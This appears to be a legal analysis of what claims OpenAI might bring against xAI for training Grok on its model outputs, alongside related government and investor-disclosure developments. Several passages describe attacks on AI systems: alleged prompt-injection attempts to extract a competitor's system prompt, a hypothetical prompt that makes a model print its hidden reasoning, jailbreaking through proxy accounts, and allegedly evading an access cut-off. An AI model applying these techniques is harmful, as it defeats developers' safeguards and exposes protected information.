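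OpenAI would also have to show that xAI was likely to distil its models again. If xAI had stopped in 2024 and deleted the answers, a court might have nothing left to forbid. A temporary injunction before the final hearing would be harder to get, because OpenAI would have to show urgency. It has known about Musk's testimony since April 2026, and a judge might ask why it waited.

The best-known American precedents for **deleting a trained model** come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. In 2019, the FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had collected Facebook users' data by deception, to delete the data and any algorithms derived from it. The company did not contest the case.

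Two later examples were settlements. In 2021, the photo storage company Everalbum agreed to delete models built with its users' photos, after the FTC accused it of misleading users about face recognition. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built with data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' consent.

These cases show that deletion is possible, but they would be weak support for OpenAI. They involved a government agency protecting people whose data the companies had obtained by deception or without proper consent, whereas OpenAI would be a private company enforcing a contract over text that its customer owns. Also, none of the models in those cases was a general chatbot with millions of users.

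In private disputes about AI training, deletion has been more contentious. Anthropic's 2025 settlement with authors required it to destroy the pirated book files but not its models. In its 2023 copyright suit, The New York Times asked for the destruction of OpenAI's models. If OpenAI asked for the same remedy against xAI, it would be arguing for an order that it has strong reason to oppose in the Times case.

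The wording of the competing-models clause is another obstacle. xAI promised not to use Output to *develop* a competing model, and selling access to the finished Grok is arguably not development. An order not to train Grok further on OpenAI's answers would enforce the promise, but an order to withdraw the finished model would go further and undo the benefits of the breach. Courts can sometimes order that, though they would want a good reason to go beyond the contract.

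A judge or arbitrator would also compare the harm to each side. Suppose OpenAI's answers made up 1% of the examples used to fine-tune a version of Grok. Deleting the whole model would destroy everything in it that xAI had built without OpenAI's help and disrupt customers who had done nothing wrong. The case for deletion would be stronger if Grok had learned most of its programming skill from OpenAI's models and xAI had hidden what it was doing.

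The burden of a narrower order would depend on when xAI used the answers. If it added them only during fine-tuning, it could return to the version saved before that stage and fine-tune it again without them, which might take weeks. If it mixed them into the first stage of training, it would have no saved version without them and would need to retrain from the beginning, which could take months and cost far more.

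xAI might also have used one version of Grok to write training examples for the next, which could then have learned from OpenAI's models indirectly. OpenAI would have to prove each step, and a court might decide that the connection was too remote. Deleting Grok 2.5 would also achieve little, because xAI released it publicly and couldn't recall the copies that other people had downloaded.

The most realistic order would make xAI delete any saved answers, stop training on them and confirm in writing that it had done so. OpenAI might also ask for an independent expert to check xAI's training files, since it would otherwise have to take xAI's word for it.

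## Are there claims beyond breach of contract?

OpenAI could bring several other claims, but on the public facts none looks better than breach of contract. Most require something Musk did not mention, such as a secret, a false name or a bypassed security measure. A claim that doesn't depend on OpenAI's terms could still be useful, because it could apply to xAI even if nobody there accepted them, and it might avoid the liability cap. The most promising claims are interference with contract, if xAI paid a contractor to break OpenAI's terms, and fraud, if xAI lied to get its accounts.

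### Copyright

To win a copyright case, OpenAI would have to show that it owns a valid copyright in the answers and that xAI copied them. Copying should be easy to show, because a developer has to copy text into a training set before training on it, but ownership is much harder to show.

A typical ChatGPT answer, such as the explanation it gives when a developer asks it to solve 3x + 6 = 18, probably has no owner. The US Copyright Office concluded in a January 2025 report that copyright protects only what a human contributed, and that with current systems, a prompt alone doesn't give the user enough control to be the author of the result. Users can still own part of an output, such as their own text if it remains recognisable, or their selection and editing of the material. For example, a novelist who asks ChatGPT to correct the grammar in a chapter keeps her copyright in the chapter.

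Courts don't have to follow the report, but in March 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, agreed that an author must be human. In Thaler v. Perlmutter, it upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register a picture for which the computer scientist Stephen Thaler had listed his AI system as the only author. Thaler also argued that he was the author himself because he had built and used the system, but he raised this too late for the court to decide it.

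OpenAI could similarly argue that the model's answers are its engineers' work because they built the model. But the engineers don't choose the words of any particular answer and usually never see it. If the person who writes the prompt has too little control over the answer to be its author, the engineers seem to have even less.

Even if a court accepted that argument, OpenAI wouldn't own the copyright, because its terms transfer any rights it has in Output to the customer. If xAI used its own account, it would own any copyright in the answers and couldn't infringe it. If it copied answers that another customer had posted online, any claim would belong to that customer. The March 2023 terms may be an exception, because they made the transfer conditional.

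OpenAI's employees write software and the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation, but a developer who trains on ordinary answers doesn't copy either of these or the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its answers. Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright protects weights anyway, because a court could see them as purely functional.

The nearest case is Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence. Ross wanted to build a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. It trained the system on questions and answers that a contractor had based on Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the points in court decisions. In February 2025, a federal judge in Delaware ruled that Ross had infringed the copyright in more than 2,000 headnotes and that this was not fair use. The Third Circuit, the appeals court for that region, agreed to review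 the decision. Ross's conduct closely resembles distillation through a contractor, but unlike OpenAI's outputs, the headnotes were written by human editors, and Thomson Reuters kept the copyright.

A valid copyright would help OpenAI because it would bind everyone, including a developer who only downloaded a dataset. For each work that xAI wilfully infringed, a court could award up to $150,000 if OpenAI had registered it in time. The court could also order xAI to destroy infringing copies. But OpenAI would have to argue that training on its text without permission is not fair use, which would be awkward because it defends its own training as fair use.

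### Trade secrets

For a trade secret claim, OpenAI would have to identify a trade secret and show that xAI acquired it by "improper means", or used it knowing that someone else had acquired it that way. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, improper means include misrepresentation and breaking a duty of secrecy, but not reverse engineering, which means figuring out how a product works by studying it.

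In a trade secret claim, OpenAI would struggle to identify the secret. It keeps its weights secret, but distillation doesn't reveal them. It can't call individual answers secret, because it sells them to the public and lets customers publish them. Its best argument is that a million answers together reveal something about the model that no single answer does.

Compulife v. Newman supports that argument. Anyone could get a free quote online from Compulife's database of life insurance prices. Compulife's competitors hired a hacker whose software collected more than 43 million quotes. In 2020, the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Atlanta, held that taking so many quotes, more than a human could collect by hand, could be improper even though each one was public. The court upheld a finding of misappropriation in 2024.

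OpenAI's situation differs from Compulife's in two ways. The hacker's software copied a large part of a database that already existed, whereas ChatGPT generates its answers on request, so there is no stored collection to copy. Compulife also offered its quotes to people shopping for insurance, while OpenAI designed its API for software that sends questions in bulk. OpenAI's case would be closer to Compulife's if xAI had run scripts on ChatGPT accounts, where the terms forbid automated extraction.

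California's trade-secret statute is another obstacle, because it does not treat reverse engineering alone as improper. In Aqua Connect v. Code Rebel (2012), a federal court in Los Angeles applied this rule to a company that had allegedly agreed not to reverse-engineer the software. On that reasoning, breaking OpenAI's terms would be a breach of contract but would not make xAI's questions trade-secret theft.

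OpenAI's claim would be stronger if xAI had extracted something OpenAI tries to hide. Since September 2024, OpenAI has sold models that reason before they answer, and it has generally shown users only a summary of that reasoning, partly to protect its competitive advantage. If an xAI engineer had found a prompt that made the model print its full reasoning, then used it on 200,000 problems, OpenAI could point to specific hidden text and to its efforts to protect it.

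A court came close to considering such tactics in OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical. OpenEvidence runs an AI system that answers doctors' medical questions, and Pathway was a competitor. In a complaint filed in Massachusetts in February 2025, OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway used stolen credentials to get into the system and made dozens of "prompt injection" attacks, which use prompts designed to make a model ignore its instructions. Pathway was allegedly trying to obtain the system prompt, the hidden instructions for how the model should behave.

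Pathway (2025) asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that OpenEvidence had not identified a trade secret or properly alleged misappropriation. According to a JD Supra commentary, Pathway described its alleged prompts as lawful reverse engineering through a public interface. Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025) presents the case as an example of how hard it is to protect proprietary information in AI systems.

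Other lawyers disagreed about such prompts. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) asked whether details can still be a trade secret if the model freely provides them. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) compares the alleged attacks to giving someone a truth drug, so it matters less that the model seemed willing to answer. The comparison suits a prompt that defeats the model's instructions, but not a request for help with algebra, which the model's owner wants it to answer.

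The court never decided the issue. Doximity, which OpenEvidence was suing separately, bought Pathway, and OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway case in October 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that the dismissal was without prejudice, so OpenEvidence could raise the allegations again, and that it planned to do so in another suit. About a week later, OpenEvidence told a California court that it had settled a similar case against Veracity Health, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025).

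That left the case against Doximity. Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al* (2025) shows that Doximity asked the judge to dismiss the case in September 2025, accusing OpenEvidence of trying to stifle fair competition. The court does not seem to have ruled on the trade-secret question since.

If OpenAI proved misappropriation, it could recover xAI's gains as well as its own losses. In the earlier example, in which xAI saved $98 million by not hiring experts, recovering the savings this way would be much easier than stretching contract law to cover them. A court could add up to twice the award if xAI had acted wilfully and maliciously. But OpenAI would have to make specific allegations from the start, as it insisted xAI should do in xAI's trade-secret suit, which Judge Lin dismissed in June, according to Bloomberg Law.

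### Hacking and anti-circumvention laws

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, lets a company sue someone who accessed its computers without authorisation or exceeded the access they had. The company usually has to show at least $5,000 in losses within a year. The claim will be hard to win if the defendant had a valid account and only misused what it received.

The Supreme Court drew this distinction in Van Buren v. United States (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. This broke his department's rules, but the court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access because he was entitled to use the database. The court compared access to a gate that is either up or down, so an employee may break the law by opening a blocked file but not by opening a permitted one for a bad reason. It left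 open whether a written rule can block access without a technical barrier.

In hiQ v. LinkedIn (2022), the Ninth Circuit found that scraping profiles anyone could view without a password probably did not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because viewing them required no authorization. OpenAI's API, unlike those profiles, requires a key, but if xAI had a key, OpenAI had authorized its access.

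xAI could be liable if OpenAI had closed the gate again. In Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), a company called Power collected data from Facebook with the users' permission. The Ninth Circuit held that breaking Facebook's terms was not enough to violate the hacking law. However, Power did violate it by carrying on after Facebook had sent a letter ordering it to stop and had blocked its network address.

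OpenAI would therefore need to show that it had expelled xAI and that xAI's staff had come back, perhaps under other names. There is no public sign of this. Anthropic might have a better claim, because it did cut xAI off, and xAI's engineers allegedly got around the restriction.

Even a successful claim might bring OpenAI little money. The federal act mainly covers the cost of investigating and repairing an intrusion, and would not compensate OpenAI for customers who preferred an improved Grok. Facebook eventually won only about $80,000 from Power.

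California's hacking statute, section 502 of the Penal Code, could be more useful to OpenAI. It applies to someone who knowingly accesses a computer and uses data from it without permission, and it allows punitive damages and legal fees. OpenAI could argue that xAI used Output without permission by training Grok on it. xAI would reply that customers own their Output, and that a court shouldn't turn a breach of standard terms into a computer crime.

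Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. To use it against xAI, OpenAI would have to identify the measure, the work it protects and what xAI did to get past it.

In MDY v. Blizzard (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that a company can use this law without proving copyright infringement. Blizzard, which makes the online game World of Warcraft, won against the seller of a program that played the game automatically and evaded Blizzard's detection software. But human authors had created the game's images and sounds, whereas OpenAI's security measures mainly control access to answers that probably have no copyright. OpenAI could argue that the protected work is its own software, but asking ChatGPT questions doesn't give a user access to the code.

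It also isn't clear that spreading questions over a hundred accounts would count as circumvention. In I.M.S. v. Berkshire (2004), a federal court in New York held that using someone else's valid password was not circumvention. Breaking encryption or forging a security check would be a clearer violation. If OpenAI won, it could claim between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention, which could add up over thousands of requests. Even so, Henderson and Lemley conclude that this law and the federal hacking act offer AI companies only "limited recourse".

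### Fraud and interference with contract

OpenAI would have a fraud claim if xAI had lied to get access. Suppose xAI's staff opened 100 accounts under invented names and told OpenAI they were building a homework app, when they had already decided to train Grok on the answers. OpenAI would have to prove that the staff knew these statements were false and meant OpenAI to rely on them, and that OpenAI did rely on them and lost something as a result.

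Companies generally can't turn an ordinary breach of contract into a fraud claim. The California Supreme Court allowed one in Robinson Helicopter v. Dana (2004) because a parts supplier had given a helicopter maker false certificates in addition to supplying the wrong parts. If xAI gave OpenAI invented names, those could support a fraud claim in the same way.

A fraud claim could be worth much more to OpenAI than a claim for breach of contract. It could provide the separate legal duty that OpenAI needs to escape the liability cap under the VanLaw decision, and it would allow punitive damages. The obstacle is evidence, since Musk said nothing about false accounts in the reported testimony. OpenAI could argue that xAI made a false promise by accepting the terms while planning to break them, but it would have to prove that xAI had that intent when it accepted.

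A claim for interference with contract would help OpenAI if xAI had bought the ChatGPT answers from another company. Under California law, OpenAI would have to show that it had a valid contract with that company, that xAI knew of the contract and intentionally caused a breach, and that OpenAI suffered harm. For example, if xAI had paid an independent data company to collect 50,000 answers for Grok, the data company would have accepted OpenAI's terms and xAI would have paid it to break them. xAI could hardly claim that it had never heard of such restrictions, since it imposed similar ones itself.

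An interference claim suits a case in which OpenAI's contract claim is weak. If the data company was xAI's agent, OpenAI's terms might bind xAI directly, and California law doesn't let a company sue a party to a contract for interfering with that contract. If the data company was independent, xAI would be an outsider to the contract and could be liable for interference. The cap in the data company's agreement would then probably not protect xAI.

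xAI could rely on another part of the Ixchel decision, in which the California Supreme Court considered contracts that either side can end at will. The court held that someone who disrupts such a contract is liable only if they also did something independently wrongful, such as committing fraud. OpenAI's customers can often stop using the service whenever they like. OpenAI could answer that xAI didn't persuade the data company to leave but paid it to break a promise while the contract was still in force. That is a reasonable distinction, but OpenAI would be in a safer position if it could also show deception.

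### Unfair competition and unjust enrichment

California's Unfair Competition Law covers business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. When one competitor sues another over an "unfair" practice, courts generally follow the California Supreme Court's decision in Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular (1999) and ask whether the practice threatens competition. Both sides would repeat their arguments about restraint of trade, but OpenAI would have to prove harm to competition for this claim.

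Under California's Unfair Competition Law, OpenAI could seek an injunction or the return of money it lost to xAI, but not damages. In Korea Supply v. Lockheed Martin (2003), the California Supreme Court refused to let a company use this law to recover profits it had only hoped to earn. If xAI used a paid API account, it paid OpenAI, so there may be nothing to return.

OpenAI could also bring a claim for misappropriation, an old rule against taking the benefit of a competitor's work. In International News Service v. Associated Press (1918), the Supreme Court stopped one news agency from copying another's fresh reports and selling them to newspapers. The case resembles OpenAI's complaint because the Associated Press had paid to gather facts it didn't own. But later courts have largely limited the rule to news that loses its value within hours or days, so it may not cover model outputs such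 as an explanation of algebra, which is just as useful for training a year later.

Copyright law is more likely to preempt these claims than a contract claim, because they don't depend on a promise by xAI. In X's case against Bright Data, Judge Alsup rejected X's misappropriation and interference claims as well as its contract claim over copied data.

Unjust enrichment would be a difficult claim for OpenAI. California courts generally don't allow it when a valid contract covers the same subject, so OpenAI would need it mainly if nobody at xAI had accepted its terms. But without a contract, OpenAI would have a weaker answer to preemption, as the Best Carpet decision shows. OpenAI might strengthen the claim by alleging that xAI bypassed technical safeguards, as Reddit alleged against Anthropic.

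California's trade-secret statute can also displace these claims. It does not affect contract claims, but courts have read it to block many other claims based on taking information, even if the information turns out not to be a trade secret. If OpenAI failed to prove trade-secret misappropriation, it might therefore be unable to base an unfair competition claim on the same facts.

### What has the US government done?

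On 23 April 2026, a week before Musk testified, the White House issued NSTM-4, a memorandum on distillation. Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science and technology adviser, signed it. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) explains that it concerns industrial-scale campaigns by foreign entities, mainly in China. These entities allegedly use proxy accounts to hide who is asking and jailbreaking to get a model to ignore its safeguards.

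Bloomberg Law's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) reports that the government promised to help American developers detect unauthorised extraction, encourage them to share information, and work with them on ways to hold offenders accountable. AP (2026) describes the memorandum as a vow to crack down on foreign technology companies.

The memorandum does not apply to xAI. It is addressed to federal agencies, concerns foreign entities and doesn't give OpenAI a right to sue anyone. As an American developer, xAI might even be one of the companies the government offered to help. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a policy memo, argues that the White House should add specific accountability measures and address the link between distillation and access to advanced chips. Even with those additions, the memorandum would be of little use against a company in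 California.

Congress has considered stronger measures. According to The Next Web, members introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act in the House on 15 April, and the Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it a week later. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) explains that the bill would require the government to assess extraction attacks and publish a list of those responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them. After committee approval, a bill must still pass both houses of Congress before the president can sign it into law.

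Just Security presents the bill as part of an American response to Chinese distillation, so xAI does not seem to be an intended target. Sanctions also suit foreign companies better, because the government can restrict their trade with the United States, whereas it can take an American company to court. To cover domestic distillation, Congress would have to decide whether breaking another company's terms should be a federal offence, even when copyright doesn't protect the answers and the customer owns them.

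Some existing laws apply to xAI. Federal prosecutors can charge an American company with hacking or stealing trade secrets, and the FTC can act against unfair methods of competition. Both would face many of the same gaps in the evidence as OpenAI, and prosecutors would have to prove their case beyond a reasonable doubt. No regulator seems to have acted on Musk's testimony.

### What did SpaceX tell investors?

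SpaceX had to describe its business risks before it sold shares to the public. In a prospectus filed on 3 June 2026, about five weeks after the testimony, SpaceX (2026) warned that competitors and "bad actors" might copy its AI technology through "model extraction or distillation techniques". Its description of the risks does not mention that xAI had used a competitor's outputs, or that Musk had said so in court.

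In the filing, SpaceX warned more generally that it could be liable for violating contracts or other people's rights if it lacked sufficient rights to the datasets and outputs its AI relies on. It also disclosed copyright litigation over the training of its models and warned of further suits over training. These warnings are broad enough to cover a claim by OpenAI, but an investor who hadn't followed the trial wouldn't learn from them that sworn testimony already existed to support one.

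An investor could argue this was misleading. Under section 11 of the Securities Act, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement omits an important fact that the law required it to include or that readers needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove the company intended to deceive them. In a 2021 case against Alphabet, Google's parent company, the Ninth Circuit held under a different securities law that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened.

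SpaceX could respond that OpenAI had not publicly made a claim, so any liability was still hypothetical even if the distillation had occurred. It could also say that investors already knew about Musk's admission because reporters had covered it widely. The filing states that its list of risks is not a representation about whether any of them had already occurred. That disclaimer wouldn't necessarily protect SpaceX from liability for a misleading statement, but it makes it harder to base a claim on the word "could".

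The size of the possible loss matters too, because a company doesn't have to disclose facts that a reasonable investor would consider unimportant. SpaceX expected to sell about $75 billion of shares at $135 each. If the liability cap limited OpenAI's claim to a $2 million API bill, few investors would care. An order to withdraw a version of Grok would matter more to them. SpaceX's AI segment, which also includes X, brought in $3.2 billion of the company's $18.7 billion revenue in 2025 and made an operating loss of $6.4 billion.

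No shareholder is publicly known to have sued over the testimony. SOC Investment Group, which did not hold SpaceX stock, urged the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine SpaceX's IPO filing, but its reported concern was the loss of xAI staff. According to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*, the group complained that the filing left out a post in which Musk described xAI as "being rebuilt from the foundations up". It also asked whether SpaceX should have considered reducing the value of xAI's assets in its accounts.
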